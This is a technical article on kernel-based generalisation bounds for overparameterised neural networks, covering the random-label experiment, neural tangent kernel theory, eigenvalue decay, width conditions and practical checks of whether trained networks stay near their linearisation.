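# Kernel-based generalisation bounds for overparameterised neural networks: their eigenvalue-decay assumptions and what they explain

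## What a kernel analysis of a neural network claims

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the function's outputs match the labels of the training examples. The network generalises if its outputs are also accurate on new examples from the same source. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. Such a network can usually interpolate, which means fitting every training label exactly, including wrong ones. Overparameterised networks often generalise well, even though statisticians have traditionally seen an exact fit to noisy data as a warning sign.

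Kernel-based generalisation bounds are one attempt to explain this. A kernel method is a linear prediction method built on a kernel, which scores the similarity between pairs of inputs. Its error on new data depends on a list of numbers, the eigenvalues of the kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a network of infinite width trained by gradient descent evolves exactly as a kernel method does. Later theorems extended the error rates of kernel methods to finite networks, at first mostly shallow ones. In June 2026, two papers extended such rates to deep networks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, treated networks with ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural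 Networks*, treated networks with smooth units. A theorem of this kind can be correct and still not explain why a particular network succeeds, because its assumptions may fail for that network or its bound may be too loose to be informative.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the puzzle its present form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings unchanged. The figures below come from runs without weight decay or data augmentation. On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

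| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

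Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so although the networks trained on random labels had memorised the training set almost perfectly, they had learned nothing that carried over to new images. Even on the larger ImageNet dataset, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

A quantity that is the same in both runs cannot explain why only one of them generalises. This rules out the number of weights and the classical measures of a model's capacity. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random ±1 labels on average. For networks that fit random labels, it is near its maximum of 1, and the bounds built on it are vacuous. Uniform stability, which measures how sensitive a training algorithm is to replacing one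 example, does not depend on the labels, so it fails for the same reason. Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference either, since adding data augmentation and weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that label noise prevents some generalisation bounds from applying to networks that interpolate their training data. If even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new examples, an interpolating network has a training error of zero and a true error of at least q. The gap between the two is then at least q however much data there is, so a theorem that guarantees a vanishing gap between training and test error cannot apply. Kernel analyses avoid the problem by bounding the error in excess of the best achievable one.

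The same puzzle arises for kernel methods. Zhang and colleagues also fitted CIFAR10 exactly with a Gaussian kernel and no regularisation, and got 46% test error, far better than the 90% expected from guessing. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2018 work by Belkin and co-authors that makes the same observation about kernel machines in general. Kernel methods are easier to analyse, however, because one can write the predictor, and often its expected error, in closed form.

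### Kernels, kernel regression and excess risk

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) of two inputs that measures how similar they are. It has to be an inner product of features: there is some list of features φ(x), possibly infinitely long, with K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs x_1, …, x_n:

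f(x) = α_1 K(x, x_1) + … + α_n K(x, x_n).

This function is linear in the features, though usually not in x. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, written H, consists of all functions of this form, for any choice of points, and their limits. Every function in H has a norm, and the squared norm of the sum above is Σ α_i α_j K(x_i, x_j), over all pairs. A function that changes sharply between inputs with a high similarity score has a large norm.

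Kernel regression finds the function in H that minimises the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty proportional to the squared norm. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the smallest-norm function that fits the labels exactly. This function is f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the similarities of x to the training inputs, K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities among those inputs, and y is the vector of labels.

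To measure success, suppose that the pairs (x, y) come from some fixed distribution. The best predictor under squared error is the average label at each input, f⋆(x) = E[y | x], and this function is the target. The expected squared error of any other predictor f splits in two:

E(y − f(x))² = E(y − f⋆(x))² + E(f(x) − f⋆(x))².

No predictor can remove the noise term E(y − f⋆(x))². The rest of the expected squared error is the excess risk, which is the squared difference between f and the target f⋆, averaged over inputs. Zhou and colleagues multiply it by one half. A predictor that always outputs zero has excess risk E f⋆(x)², so a bound above this value doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

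A kernel also defines an operation on functions, which averages f(x′) over the input distribution with each x′ weighted by K(x, x′). An eigenfunction e_i is a function that this operation only rescales, by a factor λ_i called its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are numbered from largest to smallest, and the eigenfunctions are scaled to have mean square 1. The kernel is then the sum of λ_i e_i(x) e_i(x′), and a function f = Σ c_i e_i has squared norm Σ c_i²/λ_i. A component of size 1 adds 1 to the squared norm if its eigenvalue is 1, and 100 if its eigenvalue is 0.01. The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions depend on the input distribution as well as the kernel, so the same kernel has different eigenvalues on photographs and on points spread evenly over a sphere.

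### From a network to its kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ, and θ_0 for the random weights at which training starts. For weights near θ_0, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0)·(θ − θ_0),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights and remains nonlinear in the input. It is a linear model whose features are the network's own gradients, one feature per weight, and the corresponding kernel is

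K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_0)·∇f(x′; θ_0).

Two inputs are similar under the neural tangent kernel (NTK) if the same small changes to the weights move both outputs together. For a finite network, the kernel depends on the random initial weights, and researchers call it the empirical NTK. As the width grows, it converges to a fixed function, the infinite NTK, which depends only on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the initial weights.

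In simple cases the limit has a short formula. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and trained only that layer. For two inputs of length 1 separated by an angle a, the infinite-width NTK is cos(a)·(π − a)/(2π). This gives 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle.

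The NTK matters because it drives training. Take the loss (1/2n) Σ (f(x_j) − y_j)² and let the weights follow its negative gradient continuously, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, or gradient flow. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ K_t(x, x_j) (f(x_j) − y_j),

where K_t is the empirical NTK at the current weights. Each training example pulls on the output at x in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to x. Up to this point nothing is approximate: the equation holds for any differentiable network. It does not yet describe a kernel method, because K_t changes as the weights change.

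The approximation freezes K_t at its starting value. The equation then no longer depends on the weights and becomes kernel gradient flow, which fits a kernel regression step by step. Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant in the limit of infinite width. For finite networks, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient descent with a learning rate below a threshold keeps the network within a distance of order width^(−1/2) of its linearisation. In this kernel regime, also known as lazy training, each weight moves very little, but there are so many weights that the output can still change enough to fit the data.

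As training time goes to infinity, the solution of the frozen equation converges to the minimum-norm interpolant k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, plus a term that comes from the random function the network computed at the start. Zhou and colleagues remove this term by pairing the units of the last hidden layer. The two units in each pair have identical incoming weights and opposite output weights, so the untrained network outputs zero everywhere.

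### Training one eigenfunction at a time

Kernel gradient flow becomes transparent in the eigenfunctions of the kernel. Suppose first that data are unlimited, so that the sum over examples turns into an average over the input distribution, and that the network starts at zero. The equation then separates into one equation for each eigenfunction, or mode, and none of them involves the others. If the target has component c_i on mode i, the predictor at time t has the component

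(1 − exp(−tλ_i)) c_i.

If three modes have eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, then by t = 10 training has recovered a fraction 1 − exp(−10), or about 1.00, of the component on the first mode, 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63, on the second, and 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 0.10, on the third. A mode with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes ten times as long to reach the same fraction, so the third mode reaches 0.63 only at t = 100.

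The excess risk at t = 10 now depends on which eigenfunctions make up the target. It is practically zero for a target made up entirely of the mode with eigenvalue 1. For a target of the same size made up entirely of the mode with eigenvalue 0.01, exp(−0.2), or 82%, of the original squared error remains. The kernel, training time and number of weights are the same in both cases.

Eigenvalues computed from real data spread out at least as widely. Jacot and colleagues computed the top three for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, using a network of width 10,000, and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading eigenfunction is nearly constant, so training recovers the average label first, reaching 63% of it by about t = 22. The component along the second eigenfunction takes until about t = 930 to reach the same fraction. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000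 on a target that differed from the starting function only along this second eigenfunction. The wider the network, the more nearly it moved straight along that eigenfunction at the predicted exponential rate. The narrower networks strayed from that direction and, unexpectedly, converged faster, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates the same ordering in ordinary polynomial regression. When the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the features are Legendre polynomials, the eigenvalue for degree m is 2/(2m + 1). Gradient descent therefore fits the data with low-degree polynomials as far as possible and uses high degrees to fit what remains, even when there are far more polynomials than data points.

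The same formula applies to a finite training set, but the modes become eigenvectors of the kernel matrix on the training inputs, and the labels, including their noise, replace the target. The fraction 1 − exp(−tλ_i) then describes progress in fitting the labels rather than the target. Slow modes that carry mostly noise are better left unlearned, which is why Jacot and colleagues saw the decomposition as a reason to stop training early. A generalisation bound has to address the statistical problem of how far training on n noisy examples departs from the ideal case.

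### The four links of a kernel explanation

To get from these facts to a statement about a trained network, an analysis needs four things to hold together.

1. The trained network stays close to its linearisation, on new inputs as well as on the training inputs.
2. The eigenvalues of the kernel decay at a known rate. The usual form is that λ_i shrinks in proportion to i^(−b) for some decay exponent b above 1.
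3. The target is smooth relative to the kernel, which means that its components c_i shrink fast enough for the sum of c_i²/λ_i^s to be finite. The source exponent s measures how smooth it is, and s = 1 means that the target lies in H.
4. The bound that follows from these assumptions is close to the error that the network actually makes.

In their proof for deep ReLU networks, Zhou and colleagues compare the trained network with its linearisation, the linearisation with kernel gradient descent under the finite network's own NTK, that predictor with kernel gradient descent under the infinite-width NTK, and finally the infinite-width predictor with the target. Each comparison adds a term to the error. The first three terms become negligible once the network is wide enough, and the width required grows as a power of the number of examples. The last term involves only kernel regression, and b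 and s determine its rate, with the excess risk falling at least as fast as n^(−sb/(sb+1)) up to a constant.

Eigenvalue decay affects this rate because it limits how much noise the model can fit. At a given stage of training, the model has fitted much of the labels only along modes with eigenvalues above some level μ. The sum of λ_i/(λ_i + μ), called the effective dimension, is roughly the number of these modes, and fast decay keeps it small. Zhou and colleagues state their condition on the kernel directly in terms of this sum and note that its weakest version holds for every bounded kernel. The decay assumption can therefore be dropped, though the resulting rate is slower. The smoothness assumption can't be dropped in the same way, because if the target has large components on modes with tiny eigenvalues, no theorem about the kernel will guarantee fast learning.

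Explanations based on smoothness also face a philosophical objection. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that many accounts explain interpolation only by the training algorithm's preference for "simple" solutions, meaning solutions of low norm or high smoothness. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation, so the preference helps only if simple solutions happen to suit the problem, which is a substantive assumption. A norm has meaning only relative to a kernel, and a lower norm does not guarantee better generalisation. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, transforming the MNIST images with wavelets before fitting a minimum-norm interpolant raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

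A kernel analysis at least makes the missing assumption about the target explicit, as a source exponent s that one can try to measure. An analysis that merely assumes a convenient value of s leaves that assumption unjustified.

A network may still generalise well if it leaves the kernel regime or if the target is rough relative to the kernel, but the kernel bound then does not explain why.

### What would count as an explanation

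Since the random-label experiment defines the puzzle, an account of generalisation has to give different answers for true and random labels. Kernel analyses can do this because the labels enter their formulas. Arora and colleagues took two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR and projected the labels onto the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Training fits components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues slowly, so a network should take longer to fit random labels, and it does. For the trained network they also proved a bound on the test loss whose main term is

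√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n),

where H is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values. Written out in eigenvectors, yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of the squared label components, each divided by its eigenvalue, so labels along the top eigenvectors make it small. In their experiments this quantity rose together with the test error as they randomised a growing share of the labels.

Separation alone is a weak test, because a formula can rank two data sets correctly while giving absurd values for both. The bound should also lie below the trivial value, the error of a predictor that ignores its input. A sound bound must fail this second test on random labels, and the formula of Arora and colleagues does. For random ±1 labels, yᵀH⁻¹y is on average the sum of the reciprocal eigenvalues of H. The eigenvalues average 1/2 when the inputs have length 1, so that sum is at least 2n and the bound is about 2 or more, for a loss that cannot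 exceed 1. On true labels, the same formula must give a value well below 1 to help explain why the network succeeds, and this has to be checked by computing it for each data set.

Many theorems give only a rate and leave the constant in front of it unspecified, so one cannot check them against the error measured at a single sample size. The testable prediction is the scaling exponent, which is the slope of test error against the number of training examples on logarithmic axes. A match with the measured slope is some evidence for the theory if b and s come from separate measurements of the kernel and the target, but very little if someone chose them afterwards to fit the curve. Even with separate measurements, a mismatch needs careful interpretation, because these are minimax rates, the best that any method can guarantee for the hardest target in a class, and the actual target may be easier.

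The sources differ on how well this analysis describes networks as people actually train them. Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between finite networks and their linearisations, including for a wide residual network, an architecture used in practice. Lavie and colleagues, reviewing the field seven years later, write that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit. Such networks learn features, meaning that their internal representations change during training, and the empirical NTK moves towards the target. This can greatly reduce the number of examples they need when the initial kernel suits the task badly. The theorems assume squared loss and very wide layers, and Zhou and colleagues also hold the output weights fixed throughout training.

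## Checking that the trained network stays close to its linear approximation

A kernel explanation first requires that the trained network stay close to its linearisation. Wide networks can meet this requirement because each weight has to move only a little during training. Proofs give explicit widths at which this is guaranteed, but they are far larger than those of any network in use. Anyone who applies a kernel bound to an actual network therefore has to measure how close it stays to its linearisation.

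### Why width holds the weights in place

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j),

whose output weights a_j start at +1 or −1. Train it by gradient flow on half the summed squared error over n examples, and let r be the vector of training errors f(x_i) − y_i. The standard argument has four steps.

1. The factor 1/√m carries over to the gradient for each unit's weights. Each unit therefore moves at a speed of at most a constant times √n‖r‖/√m.
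2. Suppose that the training error shrinks exponentially, with ‖r(t)‖ ≤ ‖r(0)‖exp(−ρt/2) for some rate ρ. The speeds then add up to a finite distance, and each unit moves by order 1/√m in total, however long training lasts.
3. The kernel is an average over the m units. If every unit moves by order 1/√m, the average also changes by order 1/√m.
4. The error vector changes at the rate −K_t r, where K_t is the kernel matrix on the training inputs. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix starts at ρ and the kernel drifts by less than ρ/2, the eigenvalue stays above ρ/2, which gives ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖r(0)‖²exp(−ρt).

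If each of the m units moves by 1/√m, it changes the output by about 1/√m times 1/√m, or 1/m. When these changes are in the same direction, they add up to order 1, which is enough to fit the labels. The curvature that the linearisation leaves out contributes only about m^(−3/2) per unit, so its total is of order 1/√m.

The argument so far is circular, because step 2 assumes the exponential decay that step 4 proves. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises lazy-training proofs as showing that convergence follows if the moving kernel stays positive definite, and that small weight movement keeps it so. A proof by contradiction removes the circularity. Suppose the kernel drifts by ρ/2, and let τ be the first time this happens. Until τ all four steps hold, and together they limit the drift to C/√m for some constant C. If m is large enough that C/√m is smaller than ρ/2,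 the drift at τ would have to be both equal to ρ/2 and below it, which is impossible. So the kernel never drifts that far, and the bounds hold throughout training.

### The machine-checked theorem

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) writes out this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An earlier version assumed the bound on each unit's movement, but the final version derives it by the first-exit argument above.

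The theorem covers the two-layer network with squared loss, bounded inputs and frozen biases. A paired initialisation makes the untrained network output zero. The activation function must be bounded and have a bounded, Lipschitz derivative, which allows tanh but not ReLU. The only assumption on the data is that the initial kernel matrix, averaged over random weights, has smallest eigenvalue at least some λ_0 > 0. If the network is also wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖²exp(−λ_0 t/2).

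The first of the two width conditions makes the random initial kernel close to its average, and the second keeps the kernel from drifting during training. Zhu evaluated both for tanh with δ = 0.01, on inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, using numerical estimates of λ_0 that Lean does not certify.

| Training inputs | Numbers per input | Estimated λ_0 | Width for the initial kernel | Width to limit drift |
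|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.048 to 0.066 | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10^8 | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10^15 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.054 to 0.086 | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10^8 | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10^16 |

The width required by the drift condition grows as n⁴/λ_0⁴ when the labels have a fixed typical size. Scaling up the figures for 16 inputs gives a required width of a few times 10^29 for 50,000 inputs, even if λ_0 stays the same. Zhu also found that a sharper variance estimate lowers the width needed for the initial kernel by a factor of 36 to 121 at a fixed tolerance. This does not reduce the overall width needed, because the drift condition is more than ten million times stricter.

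Zhu describes the theorem's practical reach as narrow. It is useful because it confirms that the classical argument is sound and states every constant explicitly. It covers only training error, so it does not by itself bound test error.

### The smallest eigenvalue

The assumption λ_0 > 0 means that small weight changes can move the outputs on the training inputs in any combination, so the linearised network can fit any labels. This assumption often holds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) proved it for the infinite-width kernel of deep ReLU networks with biases, on any set of distinct inputs, in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*. But λ_0 can be positive and still tiny, and both the convergence rate and the required width depend on its size.

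The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix becomes tiny when two inputs are close together. The two-layer ReLU kernel from the previous section gives 0.5 for an input with itself and about 0.497 for two inputs one degree apart, so the kernel matrix of such a pair has eigenvalues of about 0.997 and 0.003. The small eigenvalue corresponds to changing the difference between the two outputs, since the network can hardly raise one output without raising the other. Adding more inputs never increases the smallest eigenvalue, so for the full training set it is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the closest pair.

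That ceiling falls as the data set grows, because the closest pair of inputs gets closer. Among n inputs drawn uniformly at random from the sphere S^d, there are about n²/2 pairs, and the closest is typically about n^(−2/d) apart. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, proved that the smallest eigenvalue for a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network then lies between about n^(−4/d) and n^(−2/d), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 4 and n = 50,000, the bounds are 0.00002 and 0.0045, ignoring constants. For d = 4, a width condition with λ_0⁴ in the denominator would grow by a further factor of between n² and n⁴.

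The eigenvalue stays roughly constant only if d grows at least as fast as log n, so high-dimensional data can avoid the decline. But Karhadkar and colleagues also proved the upper bound for arbitrary inputs on a sphere, which implies that a single pair of almost identical images is enough to make the eigenvalue small, even in high dimensions.

The small eigenvalue weakens the convergence proofs more than it slows real training. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The bound based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed almost flat while the training loss fell quickly. Such a bound allows for all of the training error to lie along the slowest eigenvector, but very little of it did in their experiments. They derived a replacement that uses all the eigenvalues and follows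 the measured curve closely, though it assumes this favourable alignment between errors and eigenvectors.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the assumption in their analysis of deep ReLU networks by limiting the training time. Their labels lie between −1 and 1 and their untrained network outputs zero, so the training loss starts at 1/2 or less. If the loss were convex in the weights, a gradient step of size η could increase the squared distance from the starting point by at most about 2η times the drop in loss since the start, which is no more than η. The squared loss of a nearly linear network is nearly convex, so with an allowance for the difference, the weights lie within 2√(ηk) of their starting values after k steps. This bound involves no eigenvalue, but it grows with k, so the result holds only up to a stopping time T chosen in advance.

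### From the training inputs to all inputs

Many early proofs compare the network with kernel regression at the training inputs or at one fixed new input. For any fixed input x, they show that the two predictions are close with high probability over the random initial weights. The initialisations for which this fails may differ from one x to another, so a given network may still be far from its kernel predictor at some inputs. This guarantee limits how common those inputs are but not how large the gap is there, and very large gaps at rare inputs can dominate the average squared error.

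Li and colleagues point out that the generalisation analyses by Hu and co-authors (2021) and Suh and co-authors (2022) overlooked this distinction and may therefore have gaps. They argue that the approximation has to be uniform, with a single bound covering all inputs. A bound on the average squared difference between the network and its linear approximation would be enough, though, and uniform convergence is a convenient way to get one.

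Their own proof places a fine grid over the inputs, controls the kernel at the finitely many grid points, and shows that the kernel cannot change much between neighbouring points. For deep ReLU networks, the gap between the network and the kernel predictor is then at most of order m^(−1/12), up to a logarithmic factor, for all inputs in a bounded region and at all training times. The required width is still polynomial in 1/λ_0 and other quantities.

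For deep ReLU networks, Li and colleagues cover unlimited training but need a width that depends on the smallest eigenvalue, while Zhou and colleagues avoid that dependence but cover training only up to T. Li and colleagues' bound is uniform over inputs. For gradient descent, Zhou and colleagues uniformly bound the gap between the network and its linearisation, and the gap between the finite-width and infinite-width kernel methods. They bound the gap between the linearisation and the finite-width kernel method only on average over inputs, which is enough to bound the excess risk.

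The guaranteed rates are slow. Shrinking the guaranteed gap tenfold requires multiplying the width m by 10^12 under an m^(−1/12) rate, by 10^6 under the m^(−1/6) rate of Zhou and colleagues, and by 100 under the m^(−1/2) rate that holds for smooth activations.

ReLU networks have a slower rate because the gradient of a ReLU unit jumps when its input changes sign, so the proof has to count how many units switch on or off during training. Suppose the weights of a layer move by a total distance R. Units whose input starts within a small distance h of zero may switch, and these are about a fraction h of the layer's m units. A unit that starts further away can switch only if its input changes by more than h, and this can happen to at most about R²/h² units because the total movement is limited. Choosing h to make the two counts equal gives about (mR)^(2/3) switches, ignoring depth. The fraction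 of units that switch therefore falls only as m^(−1/3), as does the squared error in the linearisation.

### The width condition for deep ReLU networks

Three of the four error terms in Zhou and colleagues' proof measure how far the network is from infinite-width kernel gradient descent. For a network with hidden layers of width m, the bounds on all three shrink as m^(−1/3) but grow with the training time ηT, because small discrepancies accumulate over the steps.

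Suppose there are n = 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR10, and the target has s = 1. Let b = 1, the capacity-independent case, which holds for every bounded kernel. The theorem then sets T to about √n, or 224 steps, with a constant step size, and guarantees an excess risk of order n^(−1/2). The last column below gives the width at which each difference falls to n^(−1/2), ignoring constants and all factors of depth and input dimension.

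| Comparison | Bound on the squared difference | Width needed for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network and its linearisation | L^(14/3) (ηT)^(4/3) / m^(1/3) | n^3.5, about 3 × 10^16 |
| Linearisation and kernel gradient descent with the finite network's NTK | L^(14/3) (ηT)^(7/3) / m^(1/3) | n^5, about 3 × 10^23 |
| Kernel gradient descent with the finite and with the infinite-width NTK | L (ηT)^4 / m^(1/3) | n^7.5, about 2 × 10^35 |

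The largest entry determines the width the theorem requires, which is about 10^35. The neglected factors raise it further. The full condition multiplies n^7.5 by L^14, and it also requires a width of at least L^22 d³ n^3.5 times the cube of a logarithm, where d is here the number of values in each input. With 3,072 values per image and a failure probability of 1%, this second requirement is the larger one from four hidden layers upwards, and at four layers it is about 10^44. The result still improves on earlier work on deep ReLU regression, which needed a width exponential in the depth.

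The figure of 10^35 comes from comparing the finite-width and infinite-width kernels, so it is little guide to the error from linearisation itself. In this comparison, the proof multiplies the largest difference between the kernels by the square of the training time, then squares the product. An analyst can skip this step by computing the trained network's empirical NTK, but must then use that kernel's eigenvalues and measure the target's smoothness with respect to it.

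Even for a network of the required width, the short training time limits what the theorem would establish. The step size η is at most 1/5, so ηT is at most about 45. Since the kernel never exceeds 1, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by n add up to at most 1, so at most 45 of them can exceed 1/45. Gradient descent therefore makes substantial progress along only a small number of the 50,000 directions in that time, and the theorem does not describe a network that interpolates arbitrary labels.

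The other is the paired initialisation of the last hidden layer. As Zhou and colleagues show, the gradients of all earlier layers are zero at the start of training because the two halves of each pair cancel exactly. Only the last hidden layer therefore contributes to the kernel. In the kernel regime the earlier layers then act as fixed random features, whereas the NTK of a conventionally initialised network has contributions from every layer. Li and colleagues instead get a zero initial output by subtracting one copy of the whole network from an identical one, which keeps the contributions of all layers.

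### Choices that decide the regime

Width alone does not put a network in the kernel regime. The scale of the output matters as much, as one can see from the form in which Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, write a two-layer network:

f(x) = (α/m) Σ u_j h(θ_j, x).

Setting α = √m gives the factor 1/√m used above, while α = 1 gives the mean-field scaling, in which the output is a plain average over units. For this average to change by order 1, the units must typically move by order 1, so their features change during training however wide the network is.

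The scale of the initial weights has a similar effect. Multiplying all the initial weights of a two-layer ReLU network without biases by c also multiplies its gradients by c. The weights then move 1/c times as far to produce a given change in the output, which is 1/c² times as far relative to their initial size. The network is therefore more likely to stay in the kernel regime if its initial weights are large and to learn features if they are small. The scaling also multiplies the random initial output by c², unless a paired initialisation removes that output.

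The learning rate is harder to compare between papers because it depends on the parameterisation. With the factor 1/√m written outside the weights, the learning rate can stay constant as the width m grows, as it does for Zhou and colleagues. Absorbing this factor into smaller initial weights instead makes the gradients √m times larger, and the same training path then needs a learning rate m times smaller. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK Regime* (2026) accordingly describes the learning rate in kernel-regime proofs as usually inversely proportional to width. Its convergence theorem allows rates that need not shrink with width, and does not require every hidden layer to be wide. But it guarantees only that training reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, whereas many kernel-regime results guarantee a global minimum of the training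 loss.

For infinitely wide networks, Lavie and colleagues attribute the difference between lazy training and feature learning to the relationship between initialisation scale, learning rate and width. Large width alone therefore does not show that a trained network stays close to its linear approximation.

Weight decay is another common reason why the standard theorems do not apply. It pulls every weight towards zero and can move the weights far from their starting values, which invalidates the first step of the circular argument. Chen and colleagues proved kernel-like convergence of the training loss under the weaker condition that the overall distribution of the weights stays close to the initial distribution, even if individual weights move far. Their result covers infinitely wide two-layer networks with smooth activations, a large output scale α and a positive smallest eigenvalue, and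 the training loss converges only down to a small floor. It also requires Gaussian noise in every update, so it does not cover ordinary training with weight decay.

### Measuring linearity in an actual network

These width conditions are all sufficient, but a network too narrow to meet them may still stay close to its linear approximation, because each proof combines worst-case inequalities and so gives only an upper bound on the width needed. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, networks small enough to train followed their linearisations closely, although they were many orders of magnitude narrower than the proofs require. But a width that is ample for a short run on a small data set may be too small for a longer run, because the discrepancies in the table above grow with training time. The width needed also depends on the learning rate and the output scale.

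The most direct check is to compare the trained network's output on new inputs with f_lin, its linearisation, evaluated at the trained weights (first row of the table). Computing f_lin takes a single directional derivative per input. A stricter check is to train the linearised model separately, on the same data and for the same number of steps, and then compare the two models' predictions. This also catches cases in which the network is locally linear but followed a different path from the linearised model during training.

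The stricter check requires inputs from outside the training set. If both models fit the training labels exactly, they agree on every training input, however much their outputs differ elsewhere.

The gap must be small relative to the error that the bound is meant to explain. Let e be the root-mean-square distance between the separately trained linear model and the target, and g the root-mean-square gap between that model and the network. By the triangle inequality, the network's distance from the target lies between e − g and e + g. If e is 0.30 and g is 0.03, the network's distance is between 0.27 and 0.33, within a tenth of the linear model's. If g is also 0.30, the network's distance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60, so a bound on the linear model gives little information about the network.

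Changes in the kernel help to explain a large gap between the trained network and its linear approximation. One can compute the empirical NTK on a few hundred held-out inputs before and after training and compare its size and shape. Growth by a constant factor speeds up training but leaves the minimum-norm interpolant k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y unchanged, because the factor cancels. If the two matrices still differ after being rescaled to the same norm, the kernel's shape has changed, which means that it now measures similarity between inputs differently. The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the initial kernel then no longer describe how the network learns.

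Weight movement is the easiest quantity to record but the weakest evidence of linearity. It is usually measured as the distance the weights have travelled divided by their initial norm. In the kernel regime this ratio should fall roughly as 1/√m, so measuring it at several widths is more informative than measuring it at one. A small ratio does not prove linearity, because the effect of a movement also depends on how sharply the network's function curves in that direction. For ReLU networks one can also measure the fraction of units that switch on or off between the start and end of training. This fraction controls the linearisation error in the proof by Zhou and colleagues.

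## Finding how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay

When a network stays close to its linearisation, its error depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of its kernel shrink. Most bounds summarise this with the exponent b in λ_i ∝ i^(−b), and some theorems require the user to supply its value. Zhou and colleagues, for example, state their rate for deep ReLU networks in terms of a capacity parameter γ = 1/b, which they assume instead of deriving. For fully connected ReLU networks, b can be derived, and it equals (d+1)/d when the inputs fill a d-dimensional region. But this value describes only eigenvalues far enough down the list, and for isotropic inputs with thousands of dimensions, no realistic data set is large enough to reach them.

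### Why a kernel alone has no eigenvalues

The eigenvalues are those of the averaging operation introduced earlier, the integral operator T:

(Tf)(x) = ∫ K(x, x′) f(x′) dμ(x′),

where μ is the distribution of the inputs. Since T depends on μ, a value of b means nothing until one also names the inputs.

The two-layer ReLU kernel from the first section is K(x, x′) = cos(a)·(π − a)/(2π) for unit inputs x and x′ at an angle a. Its eigenvalues always add up to the average of K(x, x), which is 1/2, and the input distribution determines how this total is split among them. If every input is the same point, there is one nonzero eigenvalue, 1/2. Two equally likely inputs give eigenvalues of 1/4 and 1/4 if they are at a right angle, and 1/3 and 1/6 if they are at 60 degrees. Inputs spread evenly over a circle give infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, the largest being 0.125, 0.125 and 0.101.

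The eigenvalues are decreasing and have a finite sum, so they must shrink faster than 1/i. The case b = 1 therefore covers every bounded kernel.

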